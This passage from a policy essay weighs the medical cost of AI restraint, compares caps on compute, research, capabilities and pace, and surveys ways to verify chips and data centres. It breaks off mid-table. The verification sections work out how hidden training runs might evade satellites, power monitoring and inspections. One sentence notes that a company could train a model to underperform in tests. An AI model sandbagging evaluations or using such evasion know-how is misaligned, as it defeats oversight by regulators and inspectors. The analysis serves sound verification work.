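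General-purpose models have a shorter record in biology, and most of it comes from the companies that sell them. In November 2026 OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general models had used reasoning and code to design small proteins meant to stick to chosen targets. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding for five targets. *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) describes Anthropic's work with six drug developers, including Bristol Myers Squibb, and the drug programmes it has begun itself, some for rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%* that the results include an 89% cut in the time one kind of document review takes, and a cancer-therapy component that scientists made 70% smaller while raising cell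 activity tenfold.

These results show that general models can do useful biology, but not that they do it better than specialised ones. Specialised tools are already good at designing proteins that bind to a target. Abhishaike Mahajan, who has used several of them, told Asterisk in *AI After Drug Development* that BindCraft, one of these tools, may mark the point where the field was "kind of solved", though he acknowledges that others disagree. A fair comparison would give BindCraft and GPT-6 the same targets, number of attempts and laboratory tests. The document review is better evidence for general AI, since a protein model cannot read a regulatory file, but saving time on paperwork is a much smaller benefit than curing cancer.

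### What AI can and cannot shorten

AI can already speed up finding a target, designing a molecule and choosing which compounds to test. Researchers then have to test the drug in people. Amodei expects this stage to get shorter too. He argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge numbers of patients to detect any benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in about nine months because the vaccines worked so well.

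Ruxandra Teslo, a geneticist who campaigns for faster trials, replies in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that he confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Only about 10% of drugs that enter human trials succeed. Better design could raise that share, but each trial would still have to recruit patients and wait for the disease to run its course. Her example is osteoporosis, where an unusually good rat model helps companies choose drugs that work, and 83.7% of phase 3 trials succeed, compared with about 58% across all diseases. But those trials have to wait for people to break bones, so they typically follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion. Only two candidates remain in late-stage development.

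A rough calculation shows that each of them is partly right. Suppose that 2% of untreated patients break a bone each year. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drug that prevents 30% of fractures, a trial needs about 250 fractures, which means following nearly 5,000 people for three years. If a drug prevented every fracture, a one-year trial with 500 people on the drug and 500 on a placebo would have about ten fractures, all in the placebo group. A useless drug would produce that result by luck about once in a thousand trials. So Amodei is right that much better drugs would allow much smaller and shorter trials. But no one-year trial can reveal a side effect that appears in the fifth year, or show that a drug against ageing lengthens life.

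Researchers can sometimes avoid the wait by using a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that reliably predicts the outcome patients care about, such as bone density in place of fractures. AI can help find these, but according to Teslo, getting regulators to accept bone density took 12 years, mainly because companies held the data separately and nobody had much reason to pay for the work. In his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei also wants regulators to prepare to accept computer predictions of toxicity and doses, and simulated comparison groups. He estimates that getting through regulation usually takes 7 to 8 years and warns that without reform AI will "simply jam or overload this system".

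That warning weakens the medical case against restraint. If the queue for trials is full, drugs that general AI discovers a year earlier will mostly spend an extra year waiting. Governments can also shorten the queue without general AI. In Australia, most early trials need only an ethics committee's approval and a notice to the regulator, and people in the industry told Teslo that trials start about twice as fast there as in the United States. Under more moderate forecasts than Amodei's, most of the wait would also remain. The chief executive of Novartis expects AI to cut drug development from 12 years to 8 within a decade, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Health & biomed*.

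### The cost of delay

Delaying general AI could lead to more deaths even if medical treatments take years to develop. If general AI would eventually prevent a million deaths a year, starting a year later could mean a million more deaths, even if they don't occur until the 2040s. In *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*, the Center for Humane Technology describes the resulting accusation that anyone who slows AI down is "essentially letting people die".

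The philosopher Nick Bostrom has worked out the argument in most detail, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). About 170,000 people die every day, and he compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. He assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left, and that medicine guided by superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would raise the average to 1,400 years. If superintelligence kills everyone with probability x, launching it now raises life expectancy when

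(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or when x is below about 97%. If it added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%.

The 97% figure applies to a choice between launching now and never launching, which most supporters of restraint don't propose. When Bostrom adds the option of waiting while safety research lowers the risk, the best delay is often a few years. He generally favours reaching the capability quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, because researchers would learn most from studying the actual system. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an earlier post on the same question, justifies much less risk, though its author was surprised how easily taking a risk of a few percent came out as rational.

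Bostrom's model probably overstates the harm of waiting. Leaving aside discounting and some small terms, another year's wait is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than m × (1 − x), where m is a person's yearly chance of dying from ordinary causes and x is the current risk of catastrophe. He assumes people have 40 years left to live on average, which implies that m is 2.5%. If the risk of catastrophe is 20%, waiting is then worthwhile as long as the risk falls by more than 2 percentage points a year. But a 2.5% death rate among 8 billion people would mean 200 million deaths a year, while his own figure of 170,000 a day comes to 62 million. The rates differ because the model spreads deaths evenly across ages, when most of them come late in life. With the actual death rate of about 0.8%, the required reduction falls to roughly 0.6 points a year.

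Narrow medical AI would further reduce the health losses from restraint. Bostrom gives an example where people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years for safer superintelligence would then carry the same risk of dying as waiting less than ten years does now. He doubts that such a breakthrough will come soon, because new treatments must go through trials and take time to distribute. But if redirecting research to medical AI did produce one, the health losses from further restraint would be much smaller.

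These calculations count only people alive today, but a catastrophe would also prevent every future generation from existing. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic objected that Bostrom had assumed away almost all the moral and practical problems, and that people would quote the result anyway. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse this way of counting as the whole truth, but thought it worth examining as one part of it. Another weakness of his comparison with surgery is that a patient can refuse the operation.

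### A worked example

Suppose general AI would prevent D deaths each year, narrow AI would prevent a share f of those anyway, and N people are alive. One year of restraint would then lead to D × (1 − f) deaths that general AI would have prevented. Extinction would kill N people, so that year of restraint would save as many lives as it loses, on average, if it lowered the chance of extinction by D × (1 − f) / N.

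If D is 1 million, f is 60% and N is 8 billion, the year leads to 400,000 additional deaths, and the break-even reduction in extinction risk is 400,000 / 8 billion, or 0.005 percentage points. For someone who puts that risk at 1%, the year would have to remove one two-hundredth of it. The table gives results for other values of D and f.

| Assumption | Deaths general AI prevents per year | Share narrow AI also prevents | Lives lost to a year's restraint | Break-even fall in extinction risk (percentage points) |
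|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 million | 60% | 400,000 | 0.005 |
| Narrow AI is nearly as good | 1 million | 90% | 100,000 | 0.001 |
| Narrow AI achieves nothing | 1 million | 0% | 1 million | 0.013 |
| General AI prevents about half of all deaths | 30 million | 10% | 27 million | 0.34 |
| General AI prevents every death | 62 million | 0% | 62 million | 0.78 |

D and f are likely to be correlated. Someone who shares Amodei's hopes will expect general AI to save many people and narrow AI to save few of them, as in the fourth row. Someone who agrees with Javorsky will be closer to the second row. The break-even point differs between those rows by a factor of 270, so the disagreement about medicine greatly affects the result. Even in the last row, where general AI would abolish death, a year's restraint is worth it if it lowers the risk of extinction by 0.8 percentage points.

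The figures also depend on other assumptions. Medicine would lose ten times as much from ten years of restraint as from one. If the people saved would gain 10 years each, while extinction would take 40 from the average person, the starting figure falls to a quarter. Assuming that medicine would make lives very long changes little, because extinction would deprive everyone of those long lives too. Counting 72 billion future people along with the 8 billion alive now would divide every figure in the last column by ten. Considering a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity, instead of extinction, would multiply them by ten.

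Nobody can measure a change of 0.005 percentage points in the risk of extinction, so a supporter of restraint can always claim to have achieved one. The same reasoning would justify delaying almost any powerful technology. An opponent has to show that the benefit is smaller, which is just as hard. People who think the total risk is below 0.005% should reject the year of restraint in the starting case, because even eliminating that risk would not outweigh the harm from the delay.

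The calculation also assumes that restraint makes extinction less likely, but Bostrom lists several ways a pause could make it more likely. Work might move to less scrupulous developers or into secret military projects. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI leaps ahead when it ends. The pause would then have delayed cures by a year and also increased the danger to everyone.

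## Setting the limits on compute, capabilities, research and pace

Whether algorithms keep improving during a pause depends on what the pause forbids. Governments could cap the compute used to train a model, ban models with certain abilities, prohibit some lines of research, or limit how fast models improve.

### A cap on training compute

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's plan for a halt as a draft treaty of fifteen articles. The United States and China would sit on an Executive Council, which other countries might join later, and each member would have a veto. A Coalition Technical Body under the council would run the treaty day to day and propose changes to its limits.

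The treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of its compute, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Below 10^22 it could train freely. Models from before the treaty could receive at most 10^23 FLOP of further training. Without that rule, a developer could keep training one of the 50 to 100 models that had already passed 10^24 by mid-2025.

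Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared building open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and would need about two years to reach 10^24, so a small undeclared cluster could easily break the monitoring rule but would take much longer to break the ban.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit training compute instead. They would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, slightly below the 3 × 10^24 used to train DeepSeek-V3, partly because better algorithms could produce more capable models with the same compute. They call their numbers guesses. The technical body could exempt medical technology and self-driving cars from the ban, so biologists might still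 be able to train the largest version of Evo 2.

A cap on training does not limit inference, the process of running a trained model. Caputo warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) that laws on frontier AI largely assumed that bigger pretraining runs make better models, while companies were turning to methods that let a model reason for longer about each problem. MIRI's draft counts reinforcement learning as training, but it would let people keep running existing models.

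The draft treaty's permission to keep using existing models was easier to defend in 2025. Scher and colleagues write that once a model can do a substantial part of AI research, a treaty has to control inference as well as training, which takes more invasive checks. In August 2025 they thought no existing model was obviously capable of that. Just over a year later, METR judged that AI was probably behind most of the acceleration at Anthropic. If that is right, a treaty on the draft's terms would still allow the use of the models that could best help someone get round it.

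### How a fixed cap wears away

Kaplan found that most of 2026's Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and he adds that public estimates have typically been too high. His finding complicates regulation by compute. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, applies to models that took more than 10^26 FLOP, so most of that year's Claude models would fall outside it. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP, which should cover more of them. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected ten models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030, but such a count is less useful if many of the best models stay below that threshold.

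In *backslashN's Shortform*, forum user backslashN (2026) called Kaplan's figures "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking compute, because clusters too small to monitor might soon be dangerous. The figures include reinforcement learning, so the compute has not simply moved to a later stage of training. Another user replied that, given the word "most", Anthropic's largest models may have used more.

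MIRI's cap is up to a hundred times lower than the figure Kaplan gives, so it would still prevent anyone from training models like these. Sixteen H100s would need about 190 years to perform 10^26 FLOP. The faster algorithms improve, the sooner the cap would stop working.

If efficiency rises by a factor of g each year, after t years a run at the cap C matches a run that needed C × g^t at the start. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, estimated that the efficiency of language models doubles every eight to nine months, which makes g about 2.5 to 2.8. MIRI uses 3, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates about 6. The table applies three rates to a cap of 10^24. The twofold rate represents a treaty that slows research but does not stop it.

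| Yearly gain in efficiency | What a 10^24 run matches after two years | Cap that would hold capability constant after two years | Time until a 10^24 run matches a 10^26 run from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold (with limits on research) | 4 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 6.6 years |
| Threefold (MIRI's figure) | 9 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 4.2 years |
| Sixfold (Ho and colleagues) | 3.6 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 2.6 years |

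At the sixfold rate, the cap would have to fall to 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP within two years. Sixteen H100s could do that much training in about three weeks, so inspectors would also have to look for much smaller groups of chips.

The sixfold rate may be too high for small training runs. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large runs much more than small ones. In his hypothetical example, one technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. Researchers under a cap also could not test their ideas at full scale. But the rate may instead be too low, because the estimate dates from 2025 and AI is now speeding up the search for better algorithms.

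### Limits on research

MIRI proposes restricting the research that causes this erosion. In the table, cutting the yearly gain from sixfold to twofold adds four years before a legal run matches a 10^26 model. Scher and colleagues say restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they think a cap would fail without such restrictions. If efficiency kept rising threefold a year, ordinary home computers would eventually be dangerous, and Scher and colleagues do not want anyone to monitor those.

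They also worry about sudden jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 7.2. Another discovery of that size would equal nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate, and it might come without warning. A completely different approach to AI might need so few chips that a compute cap would hardly affect it.

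The treaty would restrict work on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on training across scattered sites, and on designing or making better AI chips. Officials would classify this work as either "controlled", which researchers could continue under supervision, or "prohibited", which nobody could fund, teach or publish. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, would stay legal as long as it did not advance AI's general abilities.

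That condition is hard to apply in advance. The transformer's inventors were working on machine translation, which looks like a particular use, so an official reviewing their plans in 2017 would have had little reason to object. By the time the design's wider value was clear, it was public. Officials could ban anything that might prove general, but this would block a lot of harmless work, including some of the medical research the treaty is supposed to protect.

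Research limits also work poorly against small groups. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice a large secret project, but a few people with ordinary computers might develop a new kind of AI undetected. Some progress also needs no new training, because a better way of prompting an old model can make it much more capable. The technical body would therefore keep testing old models.

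### Limits on capabilities

A limit on capabilities restricts dangerous abilities directly. It covers small models with clever algorithms as well as huge models, so better algorithms do not weaken it. However, it is hard to decide which abilities to ban and to find out whether a model has them.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that it would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry. A ban on superintelligence alone might take effect too late, since nobody would break it until they had built one, so the bill would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits and pause advanced AI development. The magazine *Reason*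 objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) that the bill would cover systems people already use.

Any list of early warning signs can be criticized for either banning existing AI or setting limits that apply too late. A law against AI that can make the training of other AI much faster would ban Claude Mythos Preview, which made Anthropic's test code run about 52 times as fast. If the law banned only AI that outperforms the best human researchers, today's products would remain legal, but there might be very little time between the last legal model and a superintelligence.

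Supporters could reply that today's best models are already too close to being dangerous. In that case, the law should specify whether companies must withdraw those models or only stop training better ones. MIRI's draft would only stop the training, so it can set a limit below the current frontier without taking existing models away from users. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

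Testing is the other weak point, because a developer can measure a model's abilities only after at least some training. A company might also teach a model to underperform in tests. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that auditors could catch this by training the model further on the tested tasks, to bring out any hidden skill, and by having AI systems search the company's research records.

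Some proposals make the limit conditional. Amodei would block the training or release of models that reach certain capabilities unless safety and security improve to match, according to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). Pachocki would have each company stop at a common limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to go on. IFP, a think tank, proposes deciding in advance which kinds of automated AI research are too risky. Companies that crossed that line would have incentives to move people and compute elsewhere, for example into new applications. All three proposals let useful work continue for longer than a flat ban would, but somebody has to judge when safety has caught up. Lifland favours a cap on research compute, which does not depend on that judgement.

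### Waiting periods

Anthropic's 14-day wait limits pace but lets the company use a new model immediately for safety and security work. Amodei also proposes a legally required wait, initially 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend well beyond that. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) described the gap between the 14-day wait and the 60 to 90 days as a sign of investor pressure on AI companies.

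Even the longer wait might gain little time. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delay is short because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so they are not independent.

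Amodei hopes that pacing will gain a year or two. In Gould and Bostock's result for a 60-day wait, each day of waiting delays superintelligence by about two days. If that ratio held for longer waits, delaying superintelligence by a year would require waiting nearly six months.

A waiting period also leaves a company free to train a bigger model, or to improve its algorithms with human researchers and older models. Amodei's version covers models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid the wait by releasing a series of small improvements, none of them significant on its own. The forum post *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes comparing each version with the last model that completed a wait, so that small improvements add up until one triggers the next wait. The wait would start when the developer files a digital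 fingerprint of that exact version with an auditor. The auditor could end the wait early in an emergency, for instance if the version was needed to stop another model that was already doing damage.

The post would let developers keep training during the wait. If they had to stop, they would have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing, and they might save up better algorithms for a sudden jump afterwards.

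### A design for the United States

The AI Futures Project has suggested four ways for the US government to pace US AI companies. The simplest is a temporary pause, during which companies could use their chips only to serve outside customers. Companies might prepare by generating training data, and their engineers could still find ways to make existing models cheaper to run.

The next option allows some research. Companies would have to spend at least 70% of their compute on outside customers and, eventually, 25% on safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. They would have to publish nearly all the code and results of the safety research, so a company that disguised capability research as safety research would pay for discoveries that its rivals got for free. The rules would close another loophole by banning companies from training on customers' data or buying data that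 other firms had generated with AI.

However, a fixed share does not cap the total, because a company that doubles its stock of chips also doubles its 5%. Published discoveries would also reach developers abroad, whom the American rule would not bind. The group itself says that a fixed share gains most of its time while models are still fairly weak, when time is worth less. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* likewise argues for going slowly through the range of capabilities where work on reducing risk does the most good.

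An alternative to fixed shares is to let companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. This would have little effect if AI contributes little to research, so people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself could accept the rule without giving up much. The public would also probably get each new model before the company's own researchers could use it for AI research, which would give society more warning. Auditors would have to decide what counts as AI research, and distinguishing capability work from safety work would be even harder.

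The last option is to cap risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to stay below a limit such as 1% a month. This would reward safer methods as well as slower ones. But three companies at 1% a month each would together create a 40% chance of catastrophe over about 17 months. By comparison, US aviation rules limit the chance of the worst kind of failure to one in a billion per flight hour. The AI Futures Project proposes such a high limit because it doubts that the United States, acting alone, could get the risk much lower while staying ahead of China.

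The group at first called this its best guess at an ideal system, though it worried that companies would pressure the assessors, or that a government might use the estimates to punish a company it disliked. By December it preferred caps on research compute for now. Assessors' estimates could easily differ by a factor of ten, while an auditor can at least count chips.

### Changing and ending the limits

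MIRI's proposed treaty would have no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once researchers have solved alignment problems reliably for years and agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. That might take decades. Before lifting the treaty, they would also want strong protection against misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to do the work.

Until then, the head of the technical body could tighten the limits at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it. Scher and colleagues like the veto because it makes the treaty hard to weaken. But as algorithms improve, a fixed cap becomes weaker every year, so either country could loosen the treaty by refusing to update it. A conference would review the treaty every three years, and at the sixfold rate, efficiency would rise 216-fold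 between conferences.

The Sanders–Casar ban on superintelligence would be permanent, so Congress would have to pass another law to end it. The AI Futures Project would adjust its shares as auditors measured how fast capabilities were growing, perhaps using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on this index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. A share that looked strict at the earlier rate might therefore soon need tightening. The group would also loosen or tighten its cap on risk depending on what China did, and move to an international agreement as soon as it could.

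Anthropic can change its own limits at any time. It calls the 14-day wait an experiment and may lengthen it. It is delaying its next pretraining run until January 2027, or longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security.

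## Verifying chips, data centres and training runs

Anthropic can keep its own 14-day wait without outside inspection, but a rival government would want proof. Most plans for providing it start with hardware, because chips have to be made, shipped, housed and powered, which makes them easier to track than an algorithm that a researcher can memorise. Frontier training also needs a great many chips. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) estimates that the compute it uses has doubled roughly every six months for the past decade.

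Inspectors would have to follow new chips from the factory into declared data centres, find undeclared chips, and check what the declared ones are computing. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for doing this. They expect that as the compute needed for a violation falls, the search for hidden chips would fail first, while inspectors could still follow new chips and watch declared sites.

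### How many chips it takes to cheat

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. Training runs get perhaps 40% of that, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. The time a run takes is therefore

time = total FLOP / (number of chips × 10^15 × 0.4).

Sixteen H100s running below full speed, at 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second, would reach MIRI's monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days and its ban threshold of 10^24 in five years. At full speed, they would reach them in a week and two years. Ten thousand H100s, at the same lower speed per chip, would pass the ban threshold in three days. In about 290 days they would reach 10^26 FLOP, more than it took to train most of 2026's Claude models. They would draw roughly 14 megawatts, as much as nearly 12,000 American homes, assuming 1.4 kilowatts for each chip with its share of the server and cooling.

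A search that can find 10,000 chips is therefore useful, even if it misses much smaller groups. A search for sixteen chips would have to cover almost every office building.

### Following chips from the factory

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favours tracking chips over searching for secret data centres. A cheater could spread a training run over many small sites, but very few companies can make the chips. Nvidia designs most of them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Three firms make the specialised memory. Inspectors could put cameras in these plants, count parts at each stage and check that workers destroy defective ones. If that failed, governments could halt production. Inspectors would also need access to China's own chip industry,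 which complicates the plan.

Once a chip reaches a data centre, inspectors have to know that it stays there. They could visit, count the chips and leave cameras behind. Scher and Thiergart think this could start immediately if governments gave inspectors access.

A chip could also prove its location remotely. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip between a server and a chip takes no more than 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. The chip signs its answer with a secret key. Anyone who extracts the key can move the chip and have another machine answer in its place. Scher and colleagues doubt that today's chips could resist a determined government.

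Tracking works best for chips that haven't been made yet. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They expect investigators to trace many of the others, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. The sites Epoch had located held only 15% of the chips, though it had looked only for large sites.

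The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) reports an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 of them into the country in 2024 and 2025. A treaty would give more people a reason to buy on the black market. Scher and colleagues suggest that police could pose as buyers or sellers to infiltrate smuggling networks.

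A member of MIRI's technical governance team guesses that chips with the combined computing power of between 10,000 and 500,000 H100s would escape monitoring. The writer thinks this is probably too little to be a major concern, partly because chips wear out, but knows of no good estimate of how fast they do.

That seems too relaxed. By the formula above, even 10,000 H100s could perform 10^26 FLOP within a year, and 500,000 could do it in six days. The guess is reassuring only if the missing chips are scattered among many owners or the owners lack the skill to use them.

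### Looking for hidden data centres

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), an early survey, lists ten ways to catch violations. Five need no permission from the suspected country: images from satellites and aircraft, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs records and financial intelligence. Three involve visits to data centres, chip factories or AI developers. The last two depend on chips that report where they are or what they are doing. Wasil and colleagues found a possible way to evade each method they examined and expected only a combination to work.

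Later work has shown roughly how small a data centre can be before satellites can no longer identify it by its cooling. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 can use the kind of chiller found on hospitals and hotels, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

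Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test of software that looks for data centres in satellite images. The software recognised every facility above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. They warn that the 10-megawatt threshold comes from this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends using imagery alongside other checks.

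The site with 10,000 H100s is only just above that line. If algorithms became three times as efficient over the next year, the same training run would need about 3,300 chips and 4.7 megawatts, or about 1,700 chips and 2.3 megawatts at the sixfold rate. In either case, satellites could probably find the site needed for this run today but might miss the smaller one needed a year later.

Electricity use can also help identify a data centre, which draws nearly the same power day and night, unlike a shop or an office. But cold stores, telephone exchanges and many factories also have steady demand. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Millions of ordinary commercial customers each use about as much power as a site at the lower end. A site that generates its own power does not show up on the electricity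 company's meters. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) points out that the evidence is then at the power plant, whose output no longer matches what it delivers.

Splitting a training run among many small sites would hide it from satellites but make it easier to find through random inspections. The same study calculates that a run of 10^26 FLOP, split into groups of 16 chips, would need about 130 host sites. If 100,000 buildings could plausibly host such a group, the chance that n random visits miss all 130 is about (1 − 130/100,000)^n, which falls to 5% after roughly 2,300 visits. If the run used a single large site instead, inspectors would need about 95,000 visits for the same 95% chance of finding it, though satellites might find it without any visits.

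With a million candidate buildings, inspectors would need 23,000 visits to catch the split-up run. That is a lot, but not unreasonable for two governments that think their survival is at stake. Each extra host also means that more people know about the secret run.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether anyone could hide from satellites by training a frontier model on 100,000 H100s on the seabed. Power and cooling would be manageable, but repairs would be much harder. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 H100s, the cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and many common faults require someone to unplug or clean a part. Heat sensors probably would not detect such a site in deep or rough water, but satellites could monitor the shipyards and cable-laying ships needed to build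 it. Teague and colleagues consider underground or disguised sites on land more likely.

Any hidden data centre has the same repair problem, because technicians have to keep visiting it. Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors interview researchers, data-centre operators, hardware sellers and air-conditioning installers.

Rewards might also encourage people to come forward. Wasil and colleagues cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that their information leads to. The bank Merrill Lynch paid $415 million in 2016 to settle a case over its misuse of customers' money, and the three people who had reported it later received $83 million. A technician at a secret military site would have more to fear than a banker, so rewards would probably be less effective there than this example suggests.

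### Inspecting declared sites

The surest way to check a declared data centre is to turn the chips off and make sure they stay off. Inspectors could do this today, but it would stop all work on the chips, including the medical research that many supporters of restraint want to protect. Most proposals therefore try to let some work continue.

Scher and Thiergart particularly favour limiting how much data can flow between groups of chips. During ordinary training, chips constantly exchange corrections to billions of numbers inside the model, whereas a model answering questions only has to send out text. Inspectors could allow fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips but only a slow one to the outside, so that the group could serve customers but could not efficiently join a large training run. They would need physical access to the cables, but not to anyone's code.

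This limit may work less well against reinforcement learning, because the model spends much of its training time generating answers, as it does when serving customers. Researchers are also finding ways to train with less communication between sites.

Chips that can only run models would avoid the problem. MIRI's *Summary* of the Scher and Thiergart report, published in March 2026, mentions a growing market for chips specialised for running models. These chips would probably be bad at training new models, but a determined government might still manage to use them for it, so manufacturers would have to deliberately design the chips to prevent training.

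Another option is "compute accounting". The owner logs every job, inspectors check a sample, and the owner tries to show that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. The accounting has to be very accurate. In a data centre with 10,000 H100s, 5% of chip-hours left unexplained is equivalent to 500 chips, which could pass MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in 58 days.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* makes the optimistic case for simple methods. It argues that if inspectors could question staff, examine hardware and read digital records, an unapproved run would be as hard to hide as an unauthorised takeoff from an air-traffic controller. The comparison is fair for declared data centres with inspectors on site, but not for data centres that inspectors don't know exist.

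### Checking the work without seeing the secrets

Neither the United States nor China would let the other's inspectors copy its best models, and companies also have customers' data to protect. So inspectors need a way to check a computing job without seeing its contents. In the MIRI working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya proposes doing this with hashes. A hash is a short digital fingerprint of data. Even a slight change to the data gives a different hash, and recovering the data from the hash is impractical.

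In Cankaya's design, network taps read the traffic on a data centre's cables and calculate its hashes. The inspectors receive only the hashes, while the owner stores the data. Later the inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the owner must feed the matching data into a secure set of computers with no outside connection. Those computers repeat the computation and release only the answer to a question both sides agreed on beforehand, such as whether an approved model was used. An owner who substitutes innocent data will fail the test because the hashes will not match.

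Each side would worry that the other had tampered with the equipment. Cankaya therefore proposes that separate devices, built by different parties, calculate the same hashes so that people can compare the results. Guards, cameras and occasional inspections would protect the cables and the building. The system should cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

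Random checks can work with a small sample because a training run involves so many steps. If inspectors check one record in 10,000, and hiding a run means falsifying 50,000 records, the chance that they miss every false one is (1 − 1/10,000)^50,000, or about 0.7%.

Verification is harder because repeating a job doesn't always give the same result. Tiny rounding differences between chips can change a model's next word, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to compare a model's output, piece by piece, with what a trusted copy would have predicted. This helps inspectors distinguish harmless noise from signs that someone has used a different model.

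*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a tap that sits between a data centre and the outside world. It would detect someone sending out the results of a secret job, but would not directly reveal the job. For that, inspectors would also need taps between the chips. They would have to rule out hidden transmitters separately.

False alarms may be the hardest political problem. A hash can fail to match because of cheating, a software bug or a bit flipped by a cosmic ray. The treaty would soon collapse if governments treated every mismatch as a violation, but if they dismissed mismatches too easily, cheaters could pass off violations as errors. Cankaya wants both sides to test the system for typical errors and agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatch, but does not specify the procedure.

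### What works now

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes six layers of checks. Three are technical: security features inside chips, network taps, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues think each layer could verify compliance on its own once fully developed. For now, only the methods that rely on people could start with little preparation, and a government could probably evade the technical ones. The table shows the obstacles to the main methods.

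| Method | What it can reveal | When it could start | Main weakness |
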